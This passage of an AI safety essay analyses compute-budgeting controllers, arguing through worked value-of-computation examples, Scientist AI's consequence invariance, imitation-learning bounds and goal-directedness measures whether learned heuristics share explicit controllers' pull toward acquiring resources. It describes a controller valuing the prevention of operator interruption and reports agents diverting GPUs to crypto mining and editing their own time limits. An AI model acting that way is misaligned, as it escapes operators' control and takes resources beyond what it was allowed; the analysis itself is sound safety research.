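Suppose the extra machines are busy with another team's work, and the real cost of taking them, including the interrupted work, is 0.30. The request then has a VOC of 0.19 − 0.30 = −0.11, and a controller given the full cost would stop. If the designer entered only the rental charge of 0.10, the controller calculates +0.09 and takes the machines. Its only error is the missing 0.20 of cost. Charging for electricity and hardware alone would not fix this, because, as Branwen notes, the right penalty for another round of computation also depends on how useful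 the result is to people.

A penalty for running longer is the easiest thing to leave out of the controller's calculation. Without one, the second pass in the running example has a VOC of 0.77 − 0.76 = +0.01, and the controller continues as long as any gain remains. The Meta-Reasoning Agent, whose instructions impose almost no penalty for continuing, behaves roughly this way.

A controller can calculate a value for preventing an interruption in the same way. Suppose the system has the extra machines and a 0.95 chance of being correct, but there is a 10% chance that an operator will end the run before it can answer. Its chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If the menu contained a way to prevent the interruption, with 0.01 deducted for using it, that option would have a VOC of 0.95 − 0.855 − 0.01 = +0.085. Nick Bostrom warns in a passage of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which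 Branwen quotes, that software that plans its own search for a solution might produce a plan that starts with acquiring more computing resources and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it.

The calculation is the same in harmless and alarming cases, but the alarming cases also require a way to block an operator, a forecast of what that would achieve, and a utility function that doesn't penalize it. A controller that schedules reasoning passes has neither of the first two. A general-purpose agent that can run commands and model the people around it may have both, and its designers would have to anticipate every way it could block an operator in order to penalize them all.

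### Removing the goal or the means

Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a design meant to be capable without being an agent. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, is developing it. LawZero's non-technical overview, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes three pillars of agency. Affordances are the actions open to a system, goal-directedness is its capacity to prefer some outcomes in the world to others, and intelligence is its ability to learn and reason. Removing any one of them substantially reduces the risk. Scientist AI keeps intelligence and restricts the other two. Its generator proposes hypotheses and arguments for a separate component, the estimator, which only gives the probability that a statement is true.

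In the running example, adding "request extra machines" to the menu gave the controller a new ability, and removing the option takes that ability away. Removing it works equally well for an explicit controller and a heuristic.

Scientist AI also needs compute budgeting. The exact probabilities it aims for would take far too long to calculate, so Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 training a neural network to approximate them, which moves most of the computation into training. They suggest adding a component that can run for a variable time before it answers, trained to find short explanations that reduce the prediction's uncertainty. This objective has the same form as accuracy minus a penalty for computation, so their plan for a non-agentic system includes something very close to a learned budgeting heuristic.

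They also argue that limited compute helps keep hidden agendas out. The network never has enough compute to do its main task perfectly, so any computation spent on a secret plan makes its predictions less accurate somewhere else, and training penalizes that. This argument depends on the system not being able to get more compute. With unlimited compute, it could pursue a secret plan without making its predictions less accurate.

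To stop the estimator from acquiring goals, the design relies on consequence invariance, a restriction on training. The informal version, in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, is that no part of training may reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The formal version uses relabelings of future events. Let Q be a predictor, J(Q) the score that training gives it, and σ any relabeling that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. The training score is consequence-invariant if

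J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ.

In one of their examples, a marker starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time, and a predictor's published forecast shifts the odds of each step. Swapping left and right is an allowed relabeling, and it turns a predictor whose forecasts steer the marker toward +5 into one whose forecasts steer it toward −5. If the two predictors fit the evidence equally well but training scores the first one higher, training is rewarding where the marker ends up, which consequence invariance rules out.

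Whether a budgeting rule trained on accuracy minus cost meets this condition depends on where the two numbers come from. The threshold rule meets it. The designer trained that rule on stored questions whose answers were recorded before training began, and the system made its passes before it gave an answer, so nothing that happened afterward could change the score. A rule fails the condition if "accuracy" means ratings from live users, or if the cost is the company's actual computing bill, because training can then favor the rule for its effect on users or on the company's spending.

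Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its own actions produce, is a harder case. Fornasiere and colleagues exclude standard reinforcement learning for the estimator because the reward depends on the effects of the outputs. But Bengio and colleagues (2025) consider reinforcement learning that only tunes the settings of a training run, and judge that it would avoid agency in the real world because it affects only things inside the computer. The controller that Wen and colleagues trained resembles this exception. Its instructions change what another model writes about a question, and the reward depends only on that text. An agent that trains by running commands on real machines and earns a reward when a task succeeds falls outside the exception.

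Besides meeting the condition, the estimator needs a training score whose only best solution is the correct probabilities given the data. A penalty for computation changes the best solution. In the running example, the policy with the highest score stops at 0.76 although further passes would improve the answer. An estimator trained on accuracy minus a penalty for computation would also learn to stop early, and its probabilities would be less accurate wherever accuracy took a lot of computation.

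The design therefore keeps the goal of saving computation out of the estimator's training score and assigns it to other components. Bengio and colleagues (2026) use a generator called the Explainer to pick the few hypotheses most worth considering, and they describe it as a device for computational efficiency. If a learned component chooses when to use outside tools, it should be judged by how much it improves the estimator's training score, and it should use a tool only to reduce error on the current question. The second condition excludes a controller that acquires machines to help answer the next 1,000 questions.

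Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be neutral, because the estimator checks whatever it proposes. So a budgeting rule for the generator could be trained on accuracy minus cost without breaking the design's rules. Such a rule could still do harm, even without having a goal or acquiring anything. Suppose the system blocks any action with an estimated probability of harm of 0.04 or more, and estimates that probability by averaging over the generator's arguments. For some action, each argument gives either 0 or 0.10 with equal odds, so the true average is 0.05 and the system should block it. If the system always considers two arguments, it lets the action through only when both give 0, which happens 25% of the time. If a budgeting rule saves computation by stopping as soon as the estimate falls below 0.04, the action gets through whenever the first argument gives 0, which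 happens 50% of the time and so doubles the check's failure rate.

Consequence invariance doesn't favor heuristics over explicit controllers. An explicit controller's forecasts, such as 0.76 and 0.77, can come from the same stored questions as the heuristic's threshold, in which case both meet the condition. LawZero does distinguish between systems by whether people can see the source of their goals. *Goals Without Authors* calls agency explicit when engineers have built it into visible parts of the system, for instance as a loop that keeps a model acting until a task is finished, and implicit when it arises from training without anyone having designed it. Scientist AI puts any agency it needs into explicit code that people can audit. By that standard, a comparison written in ordinary code is better than a trained network when nobody knows why it continues.

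Scientist AI is still a proposal, and the safety result in the 2026 paper depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on a full system. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the formal version of consequence invariance is a strong requirement and is hard to verify from a system's behavior.

### Whether a heuristic lacks the tendency

Neither a threshold rule nor an explicit controller will request extra machines if it can only continue or stop. A fair comparison of the two designs must give both the option to request them.

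When requesting machines first becomes an option, the explicit controller can choose it immediately if it can forecast the result. The threshold rule doesn't select it, because the rule doesn't refer to machines. Suppose the designer then trains a new rule with all three options, using the same score as before. After the first pass, stopping gives a total of 0.74, another pass gives 0.73, and the machines give 0.83, so training will select a rule that requests machines when uncertainty is 0.24. The new rule makes the same request as the explicit controller, even though it doesn't compare options when it runs. Leaving out the comparison delays the request until the next round of training, which gives people a chance to notice the new option, but it doesn't prevent the request.

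Branwen also treats the matter this way. He lists the "amount of computation" among the actions that make a system more like an agent, along with choosing which data to learn from and which outside resources to use. Many of his examples are networks that learned when to stop computing, which would count as budgeting heuristics here. He also says that a network trained only to reduce its errors will compute for as long as it can on every problem, which is why designers penalize each step. The explicit controller did the same when there was no penalty for extra passes, so leaving out the penalty has the same effect in both designs.

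Karnofsky gave Google Maps as an example of software that does not try to maximize any quantity. Branwen replies that Google surely tests variations on its users to increase usage. If so, Google Maps can come to behave as though it maximized usage, even though no part of it compares usage figures while giving directions. A budgeting rule can likewise reflect whatever its developers selected for, including things they never wrote into it.

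The best support for the safety of heuristics comes from an argument about chance. In his talk, Bengio uses the game of Go to illustrate it. If about one move in a hundred is good and a game takes a hundred moves, a player who moves at random will find a winning sequence with a probability of about 10^−200. A plan to seize resources against people's wishes also takes many coordinated steps, so a network is very unlikely to come upon one unless training rewards progress toward it. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues turns this into a bound:

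P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training has favored some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

This argument is persuasive for a small rule trained on stored questions to continue or stop, since nothing in its training rewards even the first step of such a plan. It is much less persuasive in two other cases. The first is when the available actions include a request for machines and training rewards better answers. A single action then earns the reward without coordination, so C may be very large. The second is when training starts from an existing language model, because the bound treats the starting network as random. Bengio and colleagues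 specify that their predictor doesn't start from such a model, but De Sabbata and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both started from one. LawZero argues that these models have already absorbed goal-directed patterns from human writing, which might include habits of acquiring more resources.

Trained agents have reportedly taken computing resources or tried to extend their time limits without any known component that calculates the value of a computation. According to LawZero, a December 2025 preprint by researchers at Alibaba describes an agent that opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company GPUs to mining cryptocurrency. In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported a case involving its AI Scientist, a research system built on language models. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments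 faster.

Both cases are evidence against the claim that a system without an explicit comparison won't take resources, but they don't show why the agents acted as they did. A language model might compare options internally even though nobody built a component to do so. Mining cryptocurrency doesn't improve an answer, so the Alibaba agent, unlike the controller in the running example, wasn't getting more computation to work on a problem. Raising a time limit is a common fix when a program runs too long, and a model could have learned it from human-written code, without any plan to gain resources. We also can't tell from two incidents how often such agents do this, or whether agents with explicit controllers would do it more.

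One agent could open network connections and start programs on the company's GPUs, and the other could edit the code that set its own time limit. A controller that could only output "continue" or "stop" could have done neither, whether or not it calculated the value of each computation.

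## What "nearly the same behavior" does and does not guarantee

Suppose a designer trains a budgeting heuristic until it makes almost the same choices as an explicit controller. How much of the controller's behavior the heuristic shares, dangerous or not, depends on where the designer checked that the two agree.

The easiest thing to check is how often the learned heuristic and the calculating controller agree on training inputs. The designer runs both on a sample of questions and counts the disagreements. If they choose differently on one question in 1,000, their disagreement rate, e, is 0.001. If they never disagree on a sample of n questions, the designer can be 95% confident that e is below about 3/n, so showing that e is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 questions without a disagreement. The two are nearly equivalent if they make the same choice on all but a small share of inputs from a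 stated distribution.

A stronger claim is that the heuristic and the controller agree on every possible input. Sampling can't establish that, but a proof sometimes can. In the example from Hay and colleagues, the counting rule simulates option B until successes and failures differ by two. It makes the same choice as the full VOC calculation after any run of results.

A heuristic that agrees with the calculating controller on every input may still diverge from it after an intervention, such as changing the deduction for each computation or adding an option, because the heuristic's inputs usually don't include the deduction or the available options. The counting rule is optimal only when each simulation subtracts between about 0.0044 and 0.0085 from the payoff. If the deduction falls to 0.001, the best policy waits for a difference of five. If it rises to 0.03, the best policy doesn't simulate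 at all. The counting rule waits for a difference of two in both cases, and at 0.03 it scores 0.44, while choosing without simulating would score 0.50.

### From training inputs to new ones

A designer who knows only e can still say something about new inputs, as long as they aren't too different from the old ones. Let P(x) be the probability of an input x in training and Q(x) its probability after deployment. Let D be the set of inputs on which the two controllers disagree, so P(D) = e. If no input becomes more than k times as likely as it was, then Q(x) ≤ k · P(x) for every x, and adding this up over the inputs in D gives

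Q(D) ≤ k · P(D) = k · e.

With e = 0.001 and k = 50, the controllers disagree on at most 5% of the new inputs.

The disagreement rate reaches 5% only if all the disagreements fall on inputs that have become 50 times as common. This is plausible because training gives a heuristic little practice on rare inputs, so disagreements tend to be concentrated there. Suppose one training question in 1,000 comes with a very long document, and the heuristic misjudges all of these but matches the controller on everything else. If a law firm adopts the system and 5% of its questions come with very long documents, the two will disagree on 5% of the firm's questions.

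For an input that never occurred in training, P(x) is zero and no value of k is large enough, so the bound guarantees nothing. Adding an option to the menu makes every input new, since no training input included that option. We therefore can't infer from a low disagreement rate in training whether the heuristic will request extra machines when it first can.

The bound also treats all disagreements alike. If L is the largest loss a single disagreement can cause, the expected loss per question is at most k · e · L. In the running example L is small. Skipping the first pass loses 0.04 and running the second wastes 0.01, so a 5% disagreement rate lowers the average score by at most 0.002. But if the system can run commands on shared machines, one disagreement might destroy another team's work. Suppose 99 of every 100 disagreements waste 0.01 each and the other does damage worth 100 on the same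 scale. The average loss per disagreement is then about 1.01, and 99% of it comes from that one case. A tester who only counts disagreements will hardly notice that case, because it is just 1% of the count.

The same arithmetic limits how much safer a heuristic can be than the controller. If the controller does something harmful on a share h of the new inputs, the heuristic does the same on at least h − k · e of them. With h at 8% and k · e at 5%, that is at least 3% of the new inputs. But if h is 2%, the heuristic might never do it, or might do harm on other inputs where the controller wouldn't. So the heuristic must share some of any harmful behavior that is more common than the disagreement rate, but it may not share rarer harmful behavior, which is the kind people worry about most.

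### When one mistake changes the next input

A budgeting rule makes many choices on the same question, and each choice affects what the rule has to judge next. The k · e bound still holds here if Q counts the inputs that the heuristic brings about, but k can then be very large. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes this problem for imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's choices from recorded examples. The copy's choices affect its later inputs, so after one error it may face situations that the expert never faced and the examples don't cover.

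Ross and Bagnell's later paper with Geoffrey Gordon, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), states the result as a bound. Let e now be the rate at which the copy errs in situations the expert would reach, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The copy's total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T² · e. One factor of T arises because the copy can make its first error at any of T steps, and the other because an error can spoil all the remaining steps. With 100 steps and e = 0.001, the bound is 10, whereas 100 unrelated predictions with the same error rate would contain 0.1 errors on average. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the quadratic growth as an inability to get back on track after a mistake.

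Ross and colleagues also cite an example from Kääriäinen in which a system predicts a sequence one item at a time, using its own previous prediction as input. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes gives 4.7 over 100 steps when the error rate is 0.001. We would get the same number if each item had two possible values and one mistake made every later prediction wrong until a second mistake canceled it.

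Suppose a compute-budgeting heuristic is trained on examples from an explicit controller that always stopped by the tenth pass. If the heuristic wrongly runs an eleventh, its input is then a longer stretch of reasoning than any in those examples, and nothing in them determines whether it will stop there or run a twelfth.

This matters less when the mistake can be undone. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most u · T · e if the error rate e is measured in the situations the copy reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it, and T is the number of steps. In the running example, the expert would stop after an unnecessary pass, so u for that mistake is 0.02. Over 100 steps at an error rate of 0.001, such mistakes add at most 0.002. If the copy deletes a file, the expert can do little to recover, so u is large.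 This is one more reason a controller that can only continue or stop is less worrying than one that can run commands.

Their remedy, DAgger, trains the copy on the situations it gets itself into. The copy runs, the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and the copy trains on all the examples collected so far. An explicit controller that is too slow to deploy could act as the expert, since it would be needed only during training.

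Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later found, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the quadratic growth isn't inevitable. They trained the copy with a logarithmic loss, which penalizes it for giving the expert's action a low probability, and analyzed whole runs instead of single steps. If the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation and the copy uses one network for all steps, the copy's shortfall grows only in proportion to T when every step earns its own reward, and doesn't grow with T when the total reward has a fixed limit. Budgeting on a single question is closer to the fixed-limit case, because most of the score comes from one answer at the end. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs didn't make the copies do worse relative to the expert.

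These better results have conditions that a budgeting heuristic may not meet. The main theorems assume that the set of rules in training includes an exact copy of the expert, and a single threshold on uncertainty usually can't copy a full VOC calculation. Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert chooses partly at random, as a controller made of language-model calls may do. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs simple-looking problems with continuous actions in which the copy's loss is exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that changing the learning procedure can't prevent this. Compounding is milder for discrete choices such as continuing or stopping. All of these bounds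 assume that the copy runs in the environment where the expert gave its examples, so none covers a new menu.

### If the agreement were total

The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an extreme case of near-equivalence. In this thought experiment, programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the tester answers, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It would reply sensibly to anything the tester typed, so no test of its conversation could expose it. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since programmers thought of and recorded every clever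 remark it makes. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Someone could in principle build a budgeting controller in the same way, by running an explicit controller on every possible state, recording its choice for each one and deploying the list. The list doesn't compare the values of options when it runs, but it requests extra machines in exactly the states where the explicit controller would. A team whose job was running on those machines loses the same amount of work in either case. If the danger lies in what a controller does, a heuristic that always agrees with the explicit controller can't be safer. Block's argument concerns whether a system is intelligent, and even if we accept it and say that the list has no goals, the team loses just as much work.

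The budgeting list and the explicit controller would differ when conditions change. Block considers the objection that a machine with last year's recordings couldn't discuss this year's news. He replies that a system can be intelligent without knowing the news, and that the programmers could update the recordings if they wanted the machine to keep up. Being out of date matters more for a budgeting list. A list recorded when each pass subtracted 0.02 stays the same when the deduction rises to 0.07, until somebody records a new one. The designer could include the deduction and the menu of options in each state and record a choice for every combination. The list would then match the controller when either changed, and would take up each new option as soon as the controller would.

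Such a list is far too long to store. Block estimates that an hour's conversation would need about 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. But he wants to refute a definition of intelligence, so his machine only has to be logically possible. He also considers a revised definition that requires a system to avoid this explosion in size. He replies that accepting it means accepting his conclusion, because it judges the system partly by what happens inside it.

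A budgeting rule that takes 1,000 tokens of reasoning as input, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, could meet about 10^4,699 different inputs. A LessWrong post, *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, points out that an infinite table could imitate an agent perfectly but that real models have limited memory. A trained rule that agrees with an explicit controller over so many inputs therefore has to use some regularity that connects them, rather than storing a separate answer for each. The obvious candidate is the value of another pass, which the controller calculates.

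### What a rule needs in order to keep agreeing

The best-known formal result of this kind comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, no matter how it was trained.

They assume an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, in which the probability of moving from one state to another after a given action never changes. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal and picks actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Someone who sees only its choices can then work out the probability p that an action leads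 from one state to another, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If p is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for an agent that can handle 101 subgoals in a row, and 0.007 for one that can handle 10,001.

In the proof, an observer gives the agent either-or goals and finds the point at which it switches from one half to the other. Suppose some action works 30% of the time. The agent must take it 20 times and can aim for either at most r successes or more than r. Its first move shows which half it has chosen. When r is 5, more than r successes is more likely (58%), so the agent chooses that. When r is 6, at most r is more likely (61%), so it switches. The observer then estimates the action's success rate as 6/20, or 0.3.

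Changing the price can reveal a controller's forecasts in much the same way. In the running example, the first pass raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.06, so the explicit controller runs it at any price below 0.06 and declines it at any higher price. An observer who sees only the controller's choices can find this gain by raising the price until the controller declines the pass. For the second pass, that happens at 0.01. A heuristic that matched the controller at every price would switch at the same points, so the observer could infer the same gains from it. These gains are the VOC before the price is subtracted, so in this sense such a heuristic would have to encode the value of computation.

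A heuristic that matches the controller only at the training price of 0.02 encodes much less. We can infer from its choices only that the first pass gains more than 0.02 and the second gains less. The threshold on uncertainty is one such heuristic. It runs the first pass at any price, so there is no price at which it switches to skipping that pass.

The penalty for each pass also avoids a limit that Richens and colleagues found in their own result. They prove that an agent that pursues only goals it can reach with its next action need not contain a world model, because it can pick the action most likely to succeed without getting the probability right. A controller that looks only one pass ahead is shortsighted in a similar way, but it has to weigh the gain from that pass against a known penalty, so its choices reveal the size of the gain.

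Real heuristics won't match perfectly, and some evidence suggests they don't need to. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the recovered models still had a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of subgoals. However, *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that when an agent is competent at only some goals, an observer can construct a false model of the environment that fits its choices equally well. The paper argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only at a few critical points, and that their behavior identifies the environment only at those points. Similarly, a budgeting rule that matches an explicit controller on mathematics problems, at prices from 0.01 to 0.05, would reveal something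 about the gains on those problems but very little about the gains in programming.

Later papers relax the assumptions that fit language models worst. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. (An agent can reach half of the best possible success rate by flipping a coin between the two halves of an either-or goal, and we can learn nothing from its choices.) Cifuentes also covers agents that can't see the full state of their environment, but only when their goals refer to the true state rather than to what they observe. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of what such an agent will observe, assuming that its environment resets between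 episodes.

A more serious difficulty for budgeting is that these agents face no penalty for taking longer. In the partly hidden environments, Cifuentes's proof relies on the fact that, without a time penalty, moving mostly at random is as good as any other way of reaching the goal. Cifuentes warns that adding a penalty might make the result false. Compute budgeting always has a time penalty, so the theorem as it stands doesn't cover it. The argument from switching prices doesn't depend on the theorem, but it recovers only how much a pass is expected to help, not a model of how passes work.

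### Encoding a forecast and searching with it

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves only that the agent's choices encode a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Suppose a rule stores two entries for the start of the running example: "continue" when the compute penalty is 0.05 and "stop" when it is 0.07. Anyone who reads both entries can infer that the first pass gains between 0.05 and 0.07, but the rule looks up one entry at a time and never uses the gain.

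A rule with limited memory could cover all the prices much more compactly by storing the number 0.06 and comparing it with the current price, instead of keeping a separate entry for each price. But a rule that estimates the gain from a pass and compares it with the price is a very simple explicit controller. So a designer who trains a heuristic on many prices to keep it correct when prices change may end up with a network that has learned to make this comparison. The theorem doesn't settle whether this happens, so researchers have to look inside trained networks, or alter them and see what changes, to find out.

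Comparing one stored gain with one threshold for using more compute is much simpler than searching over plans. A rule could match the explicit controller at every threshold and contain nothing about hardware, engineers or operators. A heuristic would need a forecast of what extra machines achieve to request them as soon as they become available for the same reason as the explicit controller, and its record of what passes gain doesn't supply one. If getting the machines takes two steps, the heuristic would also need some way to recognize that the first step, which looks useless, leads to the valuable second one. It could do this by searching ahead. Alternatively, its training data could have given it a habit of requesting resources, but then the match would be a coincidence and might not last.

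Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt (2024) about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. They conclude that adapting to a new environment takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in the old one, because the agent must also know which variables affect which. A new price resembles a new goal, since passes work as before and only the scoring changes. Replacing the reasoning model with a better one is more like a new environment, since it changes what a pass achieves. To keep matching an explicit controller that has up-to-date forecasts, a heuristic would have to work out how the new model changes the gain from each pass, which it can't do from a stored figure of 0.06.

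## Judging goal-directedness by behavior or by mechanism

The argument against explicit controllers assumes that a controller with a utility has a goal and that a heuristic doesn't. Whether that is right depends on what counts as having a goal, and researchers have proposed tests that give opposite results for the same system. Behavior-based tests depend on what the system does or would do, while mechanism-based tests depend on how it produces its behavior, for example by an internal search guided by a represented goal.

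At the training price of 0.02, the explicit controller and the threshold rule from the running example both run the first pass and skip the second, but only the controller compares each pass's gain with its price.

### Judging from the outside

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a method for predicting what a system will do. We treat the system as a rational agent, assume it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and work out what such an agent would do. Dennett held that if this method reliably predicts a system's behavior, the system really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them.

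We can predict both of the explicit controller's choices by assuming that its goal is to answer correctly while keeping the penalty for passes low. The same assumption predicts both of the threshold rule's choices, so judged by behavior, the two have the same goal at the penalty used in training. But anyone who has read the threshold rule can predict its choices from two numbers, without mentioning goals, and those predictions remain correct when the penalty changes. Nobody can read a heuristic with billions of parameters that way, so assuming it has a goal may be the best available way to predict its choices. Whether we judge a system to be goal-directed therefore depends partly on what we know about it.

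Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, has defended a behavior-based view on other grounds. He argues that whether a system is safe depends only on what it does, so a concept meant to help predict safety should depend only on that too. Otherwise, two systems that were equally safe in every situation could be judged differently. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he adds that when people discuss goal-directedness, they care about a range of possible behaviors, some of them dangerous, and that even a structural definition would constrain how the system behaves.

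This is hard to dispute if "behavior" means what a system would do in every situation it could meet, including those with new penalties for using compute or new sets of options. But a designer who has compared two controllers only on training questions doesn't know how they would behave in all those situations.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

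MEG_U(π) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ ( log π*(D | s) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

π is the system's policy, which gives the probability that it takes each action in each situation s. U is the utility we suspect it of pursuing. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and |D| is the number of options at decision D. The candidates for π* are model agents that pursue U, one for each level of competence, each as random as possible at that level. The formula finds the model agent that best predicts the system, then subtracts the score for random guessing.

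Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. (The measure ignores direction, so a mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69.)

In the first choice of the running example, running a pass leads to a score of 0.74 and stopping gives 0.70. Both controllers always run the pass, so both have a goal-directedness of 0.69. A heuristic that randomly stopped on one such choice in 1,000 would have 0.685. By this measure, controllers that behave almost identically on the questions tested are almost equally goal-directed, whatever their internal mechanisms.

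The two controllers' scores differ once the penalty for computation varies. Suppose the penalty is 0.07 on half the questions, so that the first pass loses 0.01 there instead of gaining 0.04. The explicit controller runs the pass only when the penalty is low, and still scores 0.69. The threshold rule runs it in both cases. No model agent whose utility includes the actual penalty predicts this behavior well, so the rule's score falls to about 0.15. If we instead measure the rule against a utility that always subtracts 0.02 for a pass, its score returns to 0.69. The rule therefore appears perfectly directed at the goal it was trained on, but only weakly directed at its owners' current goal.

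MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures only how a system behaves in the situations it encounters. They also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores, because a different first move can lead to different situations later. Their experiments used a grid of 40 squares, and they warn that the calculation may be intractable for much larger problems. Someone also has to choose the outcomes that U refers to. Almost any fixed rule is perfectly directed at its own actions (a rule that always outputs "stop", for example, is perfectly directed at outputting "stop"), so the outcomes have to be something the actions bring about.

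### Judging from the inside

Mechanism-based criteria depend on whether the goal itself is present inside the system, not on how well it predicts the system's choices. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known criterion. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The paper stresses that being an optimizer is a property of the algorithm the system runs, not of its inputs and outputs.

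"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching. Something can therefore be optimized for a purpose without running a search itself.

The explicit controller is an optimizer by this definition. Its search space is the menu and its objective is the VOC, even if the search only compares two options. The threshold rule, like a bottle cap, was optimized but is not an optimizer. The designer used an objective to search through thresholds, but the resulting rule contains neither the objective nor the search. Since the definition doesn't refer to inputs and outputs, it would classify the two controllers differently even if they agreed on every possible input.

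A large trained network is harder to judge. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training can produce a network that itself runs a search, because searching sometimes helps it score well. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Its search objective may differ from the one the designers trained it on.

Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioral objective, the objective that an ideal observer would infer from a system's choices. Every system has one, but it may be uninformative, as with the bottle cap, whose behavioral objective is just to behave like a bottle cap. The threshold rule's is more informative because, under the compute penalty used in training, the rule makes the same choices as a system that weighs accuracy against compute. This puts the rule somewhere between a bottle cap and an optimizer, and the definition of an optimizer has no category for it.

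*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* compares behavioral and mechanistic criteria for goal-directedness. It calls an agent mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal. It also notes that many mechanisms can produce the same behavior. For example, a maze-solving program may use a good set of heuristics or a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes and then backs up to try the next.

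Suppose one maze-solving program follows the right-hand wall, and another searches depth-first, recording where it has been and always taking the rightmost corridor it hasn't tried. In any maze without loops, the two take the same route, dead ends included, so no number of tests on such mazes would distinguish them. In a maze where the exit lies inside a ring of corridors, the wall-follower can circle forever, while the searcher detects that it has returned to a place it has already visited and tries another corridor.

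Shimi made a similar point in a comment on the post. He wrote that two such maze-solvers behave alike only in the mazes considered in training and testing, and that if they did behave alike everywhere, the difference inside would be irrelevant. So Shimi and the mechanists agree about the facts but disagree about whether to call the missing information "behavior nobody has observed yet" or "mechanism". For a designer who can't test every maze, reading the program is one way to find out what it does in the others.

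The post conjectures that an agent that behaves in a goal-directed way also has goal-directed internal mechanisms, if its goals are complicated enough and its environments diverse enough. It leaves open how much optimization can be stored in heuristics, which we'd need to know about a budgeting rule. Budgeting for a narrow range of questions under one compute penalty is neither complicated nor diverse, so the conjecture gives little reason to expect a hidden search there. It gives more reason to expect one in a network trained over many tasks, compute penalties and tools.

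### Judging by what would change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The paper argues that we can't recognize agents just by how well their behavior serves some outcome, since a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as any valve could. The rock isn't an agent under the proposed definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

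In their main example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If someone lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, the two probabilities of getting the cheese swap. A mouse that knows this will change its rule and go left, which is the evidence that it had been going right because of the cheese.

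The definition concerns changes made before the policy is chosen, when the system can still learn of the change and settle on a different policy. If the change comes afterward, the policy is already fixed, and the system has to apply it even if it no longer makes sense.

By this test, whether something counts as an agent depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, while the frozen policy generally isn't.

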